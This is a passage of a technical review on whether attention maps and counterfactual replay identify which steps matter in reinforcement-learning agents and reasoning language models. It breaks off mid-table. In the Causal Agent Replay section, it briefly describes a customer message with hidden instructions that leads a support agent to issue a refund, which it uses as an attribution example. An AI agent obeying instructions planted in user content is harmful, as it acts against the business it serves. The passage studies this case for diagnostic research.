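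| Medium and expert | Hopper | 108.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Medium and expert | Walker | 109.4 | 84.6 | 86.9 |

For HalfCheetah and Walker with data from a single policy, random attention and no attention worked as well as trained attention. The swaps between these tasks probably succeeded because the networks barely needed attention. An attention map of these networks would not show that removing attention leaves the score unchanged.

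The score measures only the outcome of the episode, though. A robot can move its legs somewhat differently and still cover the same distance, so these results don't rule out changes in individual actions.

The losses on mixed data may have occurred because the networks could no longer use the desired return, rather than because they needed their memory of past steps. In a Decision Transformer, only attention can carry the desired return from its own token to the current state's position, where the network chooses the action, so removing attention hides the desired return as well as the past. The desired return adds little when all the recordings come from one policy, but when they come from a medium policy and an expert, the network can use it to tell which of the two to imitate. Without attention, the HalfCheetah network trained on mixed data scored 41.5, almost the same as the network trained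 on medium data alone. This is roughly the result expected from losing the desired return, although the network might also have been using past steps to tell which policy it was imitating. Blocking attention to earlier steps while leaving the current desired return visible would separate the two explanations.

### A scattered map and a banded one

In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the most explicit argument that an attention map can mislead. They used hopper, the task where attention did matter, and trained a Decision Transformer on medium-quality data with a context of 20 steps. In the first layer, the attention weights were spread over all 20 steps, with somewhat less on the return tokens.

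Kim and colleagues found this implausible given the Markov property, under which earlier states give no further information about the next state once the previous one is known. They therefore dropped the queries and keys and learned the table of weights directly, using the same table for every input. The learned table was nearly banded, with each position drawing mostly on its close neighbours, and the agent performed far better. They concluded that the spread in the original map was an artefact of calculating weights from queries and keys, and did not capture the local dependences in the data.

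Such an artefact could arise from the way the weights are computed. A softmax gives every permitted position some weight. To concentrate on neighbours, the head must use the position and content information in the vectors to learn queries and keys whose products differ sharply between near and distant positions. A table of free parameters can do the same with small numbers in the distant entries.

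However, the word "artefact" covers two claims. The first is that the scattered map misrepresents how the hopper environment works, which the Markov argument supports well, since the simulated robot's next state depends on its current state and action. The second is that the trained Decision Transformer didn't use the distant steps it gave weight to. A second network with a different map and a better score can't show this, because the first network may have used the distant steps and performed worse because it did.

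Kim and colleagues set one kind of input to the trained agent to zero at a time: the returns, the actions, or the states other than the current one. Each change reduced performance only slightly, though removing past states reduced it a little more than the other changes did. This fits the idea that much of the spread-out attention had little effect. But the three kinds of input overlap, since a sequence of states reveals much about the actions that produced it. Removing one kind at a time may therefore understate what they contribute together.

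Kim and colleagues also retrained the Decision Transformer with shorter contexts. On hopper, averaged over two datasets, the score fell from 77.0 with 20 steps to 74.8 with 8 and 72.5 with 2. The drop could mean that the agent uses the distant steps, but it could also arise because context length affects training. The study's convolutional agent, which replaces attention with a fixed filter over neighbouring tokens, showed a larger drop. Its score on medium-quality hopper data fell from 90.1 with a context of 20 steps to 83.5 with 8. With three layers of three-token filters, this agent's action can depend on at most the last seven tokens, which is less than three steps. The additional steps could not have influenced its actions directly, so the difference came from training or chance. The smaller drop in the Decision Transformer could have the same cause.

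As further support, Kim and colleagues cite the swapping experiments, which they describe as causing almost no loss. That is right for HalfCheetah and Walker, and their own HalfCheetah test agrees, with an average score of 39.5 without attention and 39.8 with it. But in Lawson and Qureshi's experiments, removing attention from a network trained on medium-quality Hopper data lowered its score by about a third, from 76.4 to 52.2. Attention therefore affects the performance of such agents, though the drop could come from losing access to the current return-to-go or the most recent steps and need not involve steps far back.

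The scattered map is a poor description of the hopper environment and probably exaggerates the distant steps' effect on the outcome. It is still unclear whether those steps influenced individual actions. Finding out would take an experiment that blocks the trained network's attention to all but the last few steps, without retraining it, and compares its actions with and without the block.

A narrow band in the first layer's map is compatible with a longer memory in the network as a whole, because each layer builds on the output of the layer below. Convolutional agents of this type did best with filters that covered six tokens, or two steps, per layer, but three such layers reach 16 tokens, or about five steps back.

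The argument also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues say that their convolutional design doesn't directly suit tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state. For eight Atari games, where rewards are often delayed, they added an attention layer on top of the convolutions. The average score rose from 86.2 to 94.7, with much of the gain coming from Breakout.

### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

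VPT is a much larger agent, with 250 million parameters, that plays Minecraft from the screen image. Its developers trained it first on 70,000 hours of human play and then by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. A successful attempt takes 3 to 10 minutes, but VPT's transformer attends to only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked how VPT keeps track of its place in the task.

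Jucys and colleagues combined the maps of all 64 heads by taking the largest weight on each past frame. The last three or four frames always stood out, along with some earlier key-frames, such as one that showed a block just after the agent had destroyed it and one with a message announcing a new tool. They guessed that the recent frames describe the immediate past and that the key-frames help the agent recognise which stage it has reached. They call these interpretations speculative, and taking the maximum makes them more so, because a frame stands out if any one head attends to it, even a head with no influence on the action.

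Manipulating the input showed that attention and importance are only loosely connected in this agent. One attention head put its weight on every fourth frame. The pattern persisted when Jucys and colleagues fed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so it couldn't have depended on what those frames showed.

In the other manipulation, they replaced the 50th frame of an episode with an image of the open inventory. One head then concentrated on that frame for most of the time it remained in memory. The action probabilities still differed slightly, by about 0.1%, after the frame had left the 128-frame window and no head could attend to it, because the vectors stored for later frames already contained information from it. A negligible weight therefore does not guarantee a negligible influence, since with a sliding memory a step may have no weight in the current map and still affect the action through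 later steps.

In their main experiment, Jucys and colleagues recorded 300 frames in which VPT attacked a villager standing under tree leaves, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk, and then looked up to chop logs. Each attention head in the network produces 128 output numbers. The researchers replayed the frames with one of these numbers set to zero at a time, and recorded how the probabilities of the next action changed. They tested 8,192 changes per frame, or about 2.5 million in total.

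Single changes had a meaningful effect only when the agent was undecided about attacking, not when it was almost certain to attack or almost certain not to. In the first layer, the most influential outputs belonged to a head that nearly always attends to the previous frame. Sonia Joseph and colleagues had singled out the same head in 2023, when they replaced the output of each whole head with its average. Replacing this head's output noticeably changed the agent's preference for attacking but did not affect how well it completed its task.

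The changes may have had little effect on confident actions because the network had so many redundant signals in those moments that no single number mattered. Alternatively, the changes may have shifted the internal score as much as usual, but the shift became tiny when the score was converted to a probability. For example, lowering the log-odds of attacking by 1 reduces a probability of 50% to 27%, but reduces 99.99% only to 99.97%.

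Jucys and colleagues argue against the second explanation because the pattern looked almost identical in log-probabilities. That check works for actions with a probability near zero, where they did find some effect at the start of the episode. It doesn't work near 100%, because when a probability stays close to 1, its logarithm also barely changes. In the example, the log-probability changes by 0.62 in the undecided case and by less than 0.001 in the confident one. Comparing log-odds would settle the question.

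An agent can evidently depend heavily on its memory while hardly depending on any single output that carries it. The agent that Jucys and colleagues studied normally makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes. When they reset its memory at every step, leaving it only the current frame, it barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. Part of this drop may have occurred because the agent rarely faced a late stage of the game with an empty memory during training.

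Neither experiment isolated the effect of the key-frames, because resetting the memory removes all past frames and zeroing a head's output changes what the head passes on from every frame. A test of whether the agent uses the frame with the new tool to recognize what stage it has reached would have to alter or block that frame alone, preferably when the agent is undecided.

### What a head attends to and what it adds

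A fuller account of an attention head explains what it attends to, what that adds to the decision, and what happens without the head. Joseph Bloom attempted this on a very small agent in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. The agent moves through a grid toward a green goal square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward, and hitting a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. The network has one layer with two attention heads and a feed-forward part. It receives only the current view and the desired return, so the study concerns how attention affects a choice, not which past steps matter.

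Bloom left out the normalisation steps that transformers usually contain, which made it possible to split the score of each action into a sum of contributions. The analysis mostly follows the difference between the scores for moving forward and turning right. One of the heads helps the agent avoid obstacles when the desired return is high. It works in three parts:

- The queries and keys determine the choice between the two tokens. If the square ahead is empty, the head attends more to the desired return. If anything stands there, it attends to the view instead.
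- The values determine the contribution. Attending to a high desired return adds to the score for moving forward. Attending to a view with an obstacle ahead subtracts from it.
- The feed-forward part then amplifies the result.

When Bloom replaced this head's output with its average, the agent walked into obstacles even with a desired return of 0.9.

An attention map of this head would show a large weight on the view whenever something blocks the way. The map alone wouldn't show whether the view encourages or discourages moving forward, or that part of the effect comes from the token that loses weight. Since the two weights sum to 1, attending to the view also removes the push forward that the desired return would have supplied.

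Some of the agent's behaviour bypasses attention through the residual connection. Bloom estimated how much the square straight ahead changes the agent's preference for moving forward by this route: −3.17 for a wall, +1.42 for the goal and +0.14 for an obstacle. The agent therefore avoids walls mainly without the attention heads, so an attention map could not explain this behaviour. Other behaviour depends on the agent's position. With a desired return of −1, the agent should stay away from the goal, but averaging out the other head made it enter the goal from above, and averaging out the feed-forward part made it enter from the left.

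Bloom calls the work a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The numbers also reflect an odd encoding that represents object types by their index, so an obstacle (6) resembles three quarters of a goal (8). Even so, explaining one simple choice in a single-layer network required the attention pattern, the values, the direct path and the ablations together.

Bloom's next agent did have to remember an earlier observation. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) describes this agent, a Decision Transformer with more than a million parameters, trained on a task much like the one with the beacon and flags. The agent starts next to a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and has to turn toward the matching object at the end. In the best run, it sees the first object only in its initial observation. Changing either the object at the start or the arrangement at the end reverses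 the correct turn.

Bloom and Bailey started from how the network encodes its observations rather than from an attention map. They found a direction in the space of encoded observations that separates "ball at the start" from "key at the start". They then altered the remembered information by adding distracting objects to the observation, chosen to shift its encoding along this direction, and, separately, by changing the encoding directly. Both methods worked as well as exchanging the ball for the key in the environment. The distracting objects also worked on a second network trained on the same recordings, so their effect didn't depend on a quirk of the first.

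This is essentially the test that the beacon map lacked. It shows that the agent's later decision depends on a particular piece of information from its first observation. However, Bloom and Bailey didn't examine the network's internal circuits, so these experiments don't identify which attention heads carried that information to the turn.

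## Training agents by rewarding the steps that receive attention

The experiments so far altered the attention or memory of agents that had already finished training. Other studies give extra reward during training to the steps that received the most attention, then test whether the agent performs better. The argument is that if it does, those steps must have been the ones that mattered. This approach avoids testing steps individually, but a better score is evidence about the steps only if nothing else about the extra reward could have produced it.

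### Moving value along attention links

Two methods from 2019 began this approach. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a memory that stores a record of each step, which the agent reads by attention. When the agent reads strongly from the memory of a much earlier step, their algorithm, temporal value transport, adds the return the agent now expects to the reward of that earlier step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then credits the actions that led up to it. In the Active T-Maze, if the agent read strongly from its memory of the cue when it reached the junction, the algorithm would add value to the step on which the agent saw the cue. This would reward the move left just before that step, so attention would only have to find the memory of the cue.

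Ferret, Marinier and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, separate from the agent, on recorded episodes to predict rewards. They turned its attention weights into bonuses for the agent through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent can still reach a good policy when the weights are wrong, so only its speed of learning is evidence of whether they are right.

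### Preplan and anchor tokens

Recent methods apply the idea to language models that learn from questions with checkable answers. In the usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several responses to each question. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a comma gets as much credit or blame as a token in a decisive equation.

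Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used attention to treat tokens differently. They sorted the attention heads by how far back each one looks on average. They then averaged the maps of the heads with the shortest reach into one map, $A^{\text{loc}}$, and those of the heads with the longest reach into another, $A^{\text{glob}}$. From these maps they calculated two scores:

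$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,10), \qquad \mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{91}\sum_{t=s+10}^{s+100} A^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) is the average distance between a token and the earlier tokens it attends to, weighted by attention, with every distance above 10 counted as 10. A token with 0.9 of its attention on the token just before it and 0.1 on a token 50 places back scores 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. If its attention were split evenly between those two tokens, it would score 5.5. High values tend to occur where a new phrase begins, and Li and colleagues call these tokens "preplan" tokens. Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention a token receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later, or from as many of them as the response contains. Tokens with high FAI are "anchors".

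The method multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5, which increases both the rewards in correct responses and the penalties in wrong ones. One variant selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI, and another selects tokens where WAAD changes sharply. The best variant selects the anchors, but if an anchor only continues a phrase, part of its bonus goes to the token that opened the phrase.

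On 70 problems, Li and colleagues forced the model to use a different token at one position and then let it continue. The later text changed more at high-FAI positions than at low-FAI positions in 87% of trials. This test measured how much the wording changed, not whether the model succeeded. In one example, replacing "much" with "many" led to a different calculation but the same answer.

### Attention that leads to the answer

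A token may receive plenty of attention from passages that never influence the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, therefore designed FlowTracer, which counts only attention that leads there. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers. Working backward from the answer, where $h = 1$, FlowTracer calculates how strongly each token connects to it:

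$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

For each token, the new outgoing weights $W'$ sum to 1. FlowTracer then releases one unit of flow from the question and follows it along these weights to the answer.

Suppose two reasoning tokens, $a$ and $b$, each attend to the question with weight 0.5. The answer attends to $a$ with weight 0.6, to $b$ with weight 0.1 and to the question with weight 0.3. Then $h$ is 0.6 for $a$, 0.1 for $b$ and 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.65 for the question. About 46% of the flow from the question passes through $a$, 8% through $b$, and 46% goes straight to the answer. The tokens with the top 40% of flow get the same 1.5 multiplier. The calculation uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and everything that travels through the residual connections.

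### Gains over random tokens

Both methods used base versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by combining four others. CrossThinkQA contains questions from many subjects, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles about arrangements. The table gives accuracy in percent. The maths figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the control figures come from Li and colleagues.

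| Task and model | GRPO | Random tokens boosted | Uncertain tokens boosted | Preplan and anchor | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 4B | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| CrossThinkQA, 4B | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic, 4B | 83.9 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Maths, 4B, short responses | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Maths, 8B, short responses | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
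| Maths, 4B, long responses | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 | 48.6 |

Dong and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing tokens, so their random control should have boosted 40% of tokens as well. Li and colleagues don't give the percentage for theirs. The two papers share several authors, and their random-control scores match on every maths benchmark, so the scores probably come from the same runs. If so, both controls boosted the same percentage of tokens, and the papers are not independent evidence.

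On maths, boosting random tokens barely improved results. The 8B model scored 39.8 with every token boosted, but 32.5 when the boost went to the 40% of tokens that the preplan-and-anchor scores ranked lowest. The preplan-and-anchor scores evidently help identify which tokens are worth extra training. The evidence is weaker on ZebraLogic, where boosting random tokens produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained. The benchmark results have no error estimates from repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of any gap is due to chance.

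The gains also depend on which attention is used. On short maths responses with the 4B model, averaging over all heads lowered the preplan-and-anchor score from 39.2 to 36.5, below plain GRPO, and sampling layers from the whole network lowered it to 35.1. In the variant that uses FAI alone, also counting attention from the nearest ten tokens lowered the score from 38.2 to 34.8. If a gain shows that attention found the important tokens, these drops should show that most attention missed them, and that an ordinary map averaged over heads and layers would have been a poor guide. The final settings scored best in each comparison, and the comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results, so part of the gain may come from choosing settings that happened to do well on those benchmarks.

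### Credit for punctuation

When Dong and colleagues gave credit in proportion to flow on the 4B model, the maths average was 28.7, compared with 37.1 for plain GRPO and 39.4 for a flat bonus. A few tokens carry most of the flow, so they dominated the updates. Compressing the flow with a logarithm raised the average to 37.4, still below the flat bonus. If flow measured how much each token contributed, proportional credit should have worked at least as well as the flat bonus. Flow was useful for training only as a rough way to divide tokens into two groups.

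Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks. When Dong and colleagues boosted only these tokens, the score rose to 38.8, which was about three quarters of the way to the full gain. Boosting only high-flow content words gave 37.6. Boosting punctuation without regard to attention would show whether the flow calculation improves on simply favoring punctuation.

One reason to expect a mismatch is that a position can hold information the rest of the response needs even when the choice of token there hardly mattered. Attention to a comma, for example, depends on the information stored at its position, which may summarise the clause before it, but the multiplier strengthens the model's choice to write a comma there.

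Dong and colleagues also cut off responses to school maths problems at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the earlier tokens, and let the model finish. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow tokens. This is more direct evidence that later text depends on high-flow tokens than a training gain is. Still, blocking the most attended tokens also forces the largest shift of attention onto other tokens, and in the published examples the model wrote nonsense.

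### Attention used to shorten reasoning

In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked with whole steps of reasoning and aimed to make the reasoning shorter. For 300 fairly easy questions, they had three other language models label each step of a correct response as necessary or redundant, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each attention head, they measured how much attention each step received, per token, from the final written solution. The best heads gave a necessary step more attention than a redundant one in 95% or 96% of pairs. Most heads performed at chance or worse.

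ATTNPO uses the three best heads. It starts from an advantage that favours short correct responses. If a correct response has a positive advantage, ATTNPO reduces the advantage for steps that receive little attention. If a correct response has a negative advantage, usually because it is long, ATTNPO removes the penalty from steps that receive a lot of attention. Wrong responses keep their original advantage.

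Nie and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and tested them on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 54.5 | 8,005 |
| 1.5B | Uniform length penalty | 62.2 | 4,046 |
| 1.5B | ATTNPO | 61.8 | 3,114 |
| 7B | None | 70.2 | 6,561 |
| 7B | Uniform length penalty | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| 7B | ATTNPO | 73.1 | 2,922 |

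The uniform penalty accounts for all the improvement in accuracy. Using attention to adjust the rewards made responses 23% to 31% shorter at almost the same accuracy. The published ablations vary the two rules, the number of heads and the adjustments for difficulty, but none scales the rewards for an equal number of randomly chosen steps. Reducing the reward for any set of steps in correct responses might also shorten the responses.

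Nie and colleagues' evidence that attention separates useful steps from useless ones comes mainly from the labels. They also deleted steps from the reasoning on a harder benchmark. Deleting the 30% with the highest scores reduced success, while deleting the lowest 30% made little difference. But the final solution restates the steps that the answer needs, so a head that helps to copy text would attend to those steps too. And since they used the labels to choose the heads, the result doesn't support judging a step's importance by the attention of a head that nobody has checked.

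### Teaching a network where to attend

In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) used tasks in which they knew which past observations each decision required, and trained attention toward those observations. Their method, AttentionTuner, uses imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions. A program marks pairs of steps $(p, q)$ where the decision at $q$ requires the observation at $p$. During training, a second loss pushes one first-layer attention head to attend from $q$ only to $p$. This loss does not constrain the other heads.

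The table shows success rates in percent, with 90% confidence intervals over at least five training runs.

| Task | What the agent must remember | Ordinary transformer | AttentionTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | A sequence of commands | 20.8 ± 42.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Mystery Path | Where it strayed off an invisible path | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.4 |
| Searing Spotlights | Its own past moves while invisible | 62.2 ± 5.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 |
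| Hallway | An object in the first room | 53.2 ± 28.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Ordering | The order of 18 objects | 59.4 ± 22.9 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Counting | Whether a count is odd or even | 6 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 0.4 |

On Mortar Mayhem, Hallway and Ordering, some runs of the ordinary transformer succeeded almost every time and others almost never. With guidance, it succeeded reliably. In some tests, Yue and colleagues improved learning by marking only 0.1% of the demonstrations.

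These results show that attending to the right observations can help a network learn, but because the program supplied those observations, they don't show that an unguided network's attention identifies them. Counting also shows that attending to the right steps may not be enough, since the network must still combine the information from them. On Searing Spotlights, the program marked all earlier actions, which gave the head nothing specific to focus on.

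Yue and colleagues describe the benefit as better long-term credit assignment, but imitation learning largely avoids that problem. The expert's action shows the network the right choice at every step, so the network doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Instead, it has to learn which observations to remember.

### Better memory without better credit

In their T-Maze experiments, Ni and colleagues trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, using either a transformer or an LSTM (an older recurrent network) as the memory. The agents with transformers succeeded in far longer Passive mazes than Active ones, so Ni and colleagues concluded that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. Transformers also performed poorly on some tasks with only short dependencies because they needed more data.

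Their survey of benchmarks shows why earlier successes had left the matter open. Atari games and MuJoCo robots need little memory, and most of their rewards arrive soon after the actions that earn them. Other popular tests require both memory and long-range credit assignment. A T-Maze from 2001 requires both over the full length of the episode, so an agent could fail for lack of either. Some tests isolate long-range credit assignment, such as Umbrella Length, where an early choice affects a reward at the end but the agent doesn't need to remember anything.

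The result fits how these agents learn. Credit assignment length corresponds to the number of one-step updates needed to carry value backward before the agent prefers the right action. Replacing the memory network changes what past information the policy can use at the junction, but the learning algorithm still has to connect the final reward with the first move. This counts against the Decision Transformer paper's suggestion that self-attention assigns credit because it links distant steps directly.

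It doesn't contradict the gains from FlowTracer or temporal value transport, since those methods change the learning algorithm and use attention to move or rescale the reward. The Active T-Maze would still be a good test for them, because we know which action deserves the credit there. For maths problems, nobody has a list of the decisive tokens to compare with the ones that received a bonus.

### Why a better score need not mean better credit

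A random control matches the number of boosted tokens but not how much boosting them changes the model. When a model chooses a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that token's own score is $1-p$. A multiplier of 1.5 raises this from 0.5 to 0.75 for a token chosen with probability 0.5, but only from 0.001 to 0.0015 for one chosen with probability 0.999. Li and colleagues found that tokens with high WAAD are more uncertain than average (entropy of 0.361 against 0.239), so boosting them changes the model more than boosting the same number of random tokens. Uncertainty can't fully explain the benefit, because boosting the most uncertain tokens helped less than boosting tokens selected by attention scores. A random control matched for uncertainty would still be a fairer comparison.

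High-FAI tokens also become more common as a response approaches its answer, so the FAI bonus shifts training toward the end of the text. Random tokens spread evenly over the response don't reproduce this shift. A control could draw random tokens with the same distribution of positions and punctuation as the high-FAI tokens.

An extra loss can also act as regularisation, a constraint on the network that helps it on new cases. On Mystery Path, AttentionTuner and the ordinary transformer had nearly identical learning curves after the first 50 passes through the data, yet AttentionTuner succeeded slightly more often in the end. The cause may be guidance toward the right steps, or it may be the pressure on one head to attend to only a few steps. Training that head to attend to the same number of wrong steps would distinguish between these explanations.

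Attention can improve training without scoring individual steps. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a small network called APRM to give each response a single score based on the language model's attention maps and hidden states (its internal vectors). Adding this score to the reward raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, APRM ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 78.6% of the time, and shuffling the attention maps lowered this to 62.5%. But APRM was sensitive to shuffling because part of its training taught it to give disturbed maps lower scores. Without that part, it ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly, and 76.2% after shuffling, so most of the useful information was apparently in the hidden states.

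Even with perfect controls, the steps most useful for training can differ from the steps that most affect the outcome. For a choice between two actions, the expected policy gradient with respect to the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action and $\Delta$ is how much more return it brings. Suppose an agent in the Active T-Maze already makes the opening move left 99.9% of the time, and that this move is worth half the reward. The gradient is 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0005. If another move is worth only 0.01 but the agent gets it right just 60% of the time, its gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.0024. The second gradient is nearly five times larger, although the move's effect on the return is fifty times smaller. A training method that concentrated on the second move would improve the agent faster, but it would wrongly rank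 that move as having more effect on the return.

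## Re-running an episode with one step changed

Executed replay directly measures how an action affects the return. The investigator restores the environment and the agent's history to the moment before a step, forces an action, and lets the agent finish the episode under its usual policy. Agents and environments both behave partly at random, so the investigator repeats this many times for each action and compares how often the episode succeeds.

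Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, estimates the effect of the action at step $t$ as

$$\hat A(t) = \hat p_{\text{actual}}(t) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\hat p_k(t)$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of re-runs that succeed after the action the agent took, and $\hat p_k$ is the share that succeed after the $k$-th of four alternatives. For the opening move left in the Active T-Maze, with a move right as the only alternative, this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the move's total effect on the outcome. The method works without access to the network and does not show what the network attended to.

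Researchers can change something other than an action. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and replays the episode from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) starts from failed episodes and looks for single steps that, when replaced, turn failure into success. Researchers also resample single sentences of a model's reasoning. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods of this kind as the closest approximation to a step's local marginal contribution.

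### Why the actual action has to run again

It is useful to re-run the actual action as well as the alternatives, because the recorded episode shows only one of the ways that action could have turned out. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time from some step onward, whichever action it takes there, and it happened to fail in the recorded episode. If the alternatives succeed in 30% of re-runs, comparing them with the recorded failure makes the step look responsible for a difference of 30 percentage points. Re-running the actual action also gives 30%, so the difference disappears.

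A re-run can succeed by luck even when the action is unchanged. When Zhang re-ran 30 failed episodes of a language-model agent, keeping the agent's original action at the tested step, the re-runs succeeded 4.1% of the time, averaged over the tested steps. A single flip from failure to success is therefore weak evidence that the change mattered, unless the investigator knows how often the original action would have succeeded.

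### From default actions to learned masks

Substituting actions is an older idea than language-model agents. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) studied in which states a trained policy's decisions matter, and in which a simple default, such as repeating the previous action, would do as well. They ran many episodes, and each time the agent reached a new state, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the policy's action there with the default. An episode passed if its reward exceeded a threshold. For each state, they counted passes and failures with the policy's action and with the default. They then ranked the states from these counts, using formulas from software testing that rank the lines of a program by how closely they are associated with failed runs.

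The default action is substituted at random places, so the counts come from an experiment and not just from recordings. But each episode contains many substitutions, so a state's score reflects how much the decision matters to an agent that also takes default actions elsewhere. This may differ from how much it matters to the original agent.

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's actions in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. The table shows the percentage of the policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its reward in some of the environments.

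| Environment | States kept, by ranking | States kept, random order | Steps the policy controlled, by ranking | Steps the policy controlled, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| MiniGrid (a grid maze) | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| StarGunner | 40 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The CartPole result is impressive, since the default could replace the policy on 78% of steps. The StarGunner result is much weaker than its share of states suggests, because the agent hardly ever visited the discarded states and the policy still controlled 99% of steps. In 6 of 23 Atari games, no reduced policy reached 90% of the original reward, partly because the test episodes missed many states that the agent later met. Using random actions as the default gave similar or slightly worse results.

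McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the software-testing formulas with a causal effect. This effect is the expected return when the agent takes its own action at one step, minus the expected return when it takes a random action there and otherwise follows its policy. It is essentially Zhang's formula with random actions as the alternatives. On twenty grid environments with lava to avoid, the new ranking did about as well as the old one. They left combinations of decisions to future work.

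Re-running episodes for each new question is slow, so Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a second network to predict where random actions do no harm. At every step, this mask network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. It is trained to replace many actions while keeping the agent's expected return close to its original value. A state is scored as more important the less likely the network is to replace the agent's action there. In Pong, the network kept the agent's actions when the ball was approaching its paddle and randomised them when the ball was flying away. Over ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

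Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask's scores by replaying episodes. They replaced the agent's actions with random ones during the stretch that a method rated most critical, then let the agent finish the game. Doing this to the stretches StateMask chose changed the reward more than doing it to those chosen by three earlier methods. Each stretch was continuous and covered 10% to 40% of an episode, so the test supports the mask's choice of region more than its score for any single step. *RICE* (2024) reused the mask to help retrain agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues extended it to teams of agents in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). They judged repeated random re-runs for every agent in a team to be highly inefficient.

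Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may miss steps that offset each other. If an episode contains an excellent move and an equally harmful blunder, randomising both may leave the return unchanged, so the mask can rate both as unimportant. A similar problem arises when either of two moves is enough for success. The mask can safely randomise one but not both, and which one it leaves unchanged is arbitrary.

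### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) applies replay to language-model agents. Its program treats an episode as a structural causal model and offers five interventions at a step: redraw the action from the same policy, force a chosen action, replace the result that a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. To find causes, the program mainly uses redrawing. It keeps all earlier steps unchanged, redraws one action, lets the agent continue, and reports how far the probability of a bad outcome moves from the recorded one, with a confidence interval.

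In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The support agent finds the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and then sends the customer a polite confirmation. Shah argues that it is a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because it only carried out the earlier decision. Asking another language model to find the responsible step works badly. On the Who&When benchmark, the best such method identified the right step about 14% of the time.

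Shah points out that when the agent redraws an early action, it also redraws everything after it, including the decision that mattered. An irrelevant early step can therefore appear to have a large effect. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with a chain of four actions, each either 0 or 1. The first three are independent coin flips. The fourth copies the second with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth actions, so steps 1 and 3 have no effect on it. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1, 1 and the outcome was 1.

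The table gives the expected drop in the outcome under three methods. The first two result columns are Mahale's, and the last applies Zhang's formula to the same chain, with the opposite action as the only alternative.

| Step | Role | Redrawn, later steps random | Redrawn, later steps keep their original noise | Actual action re-run, minus the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
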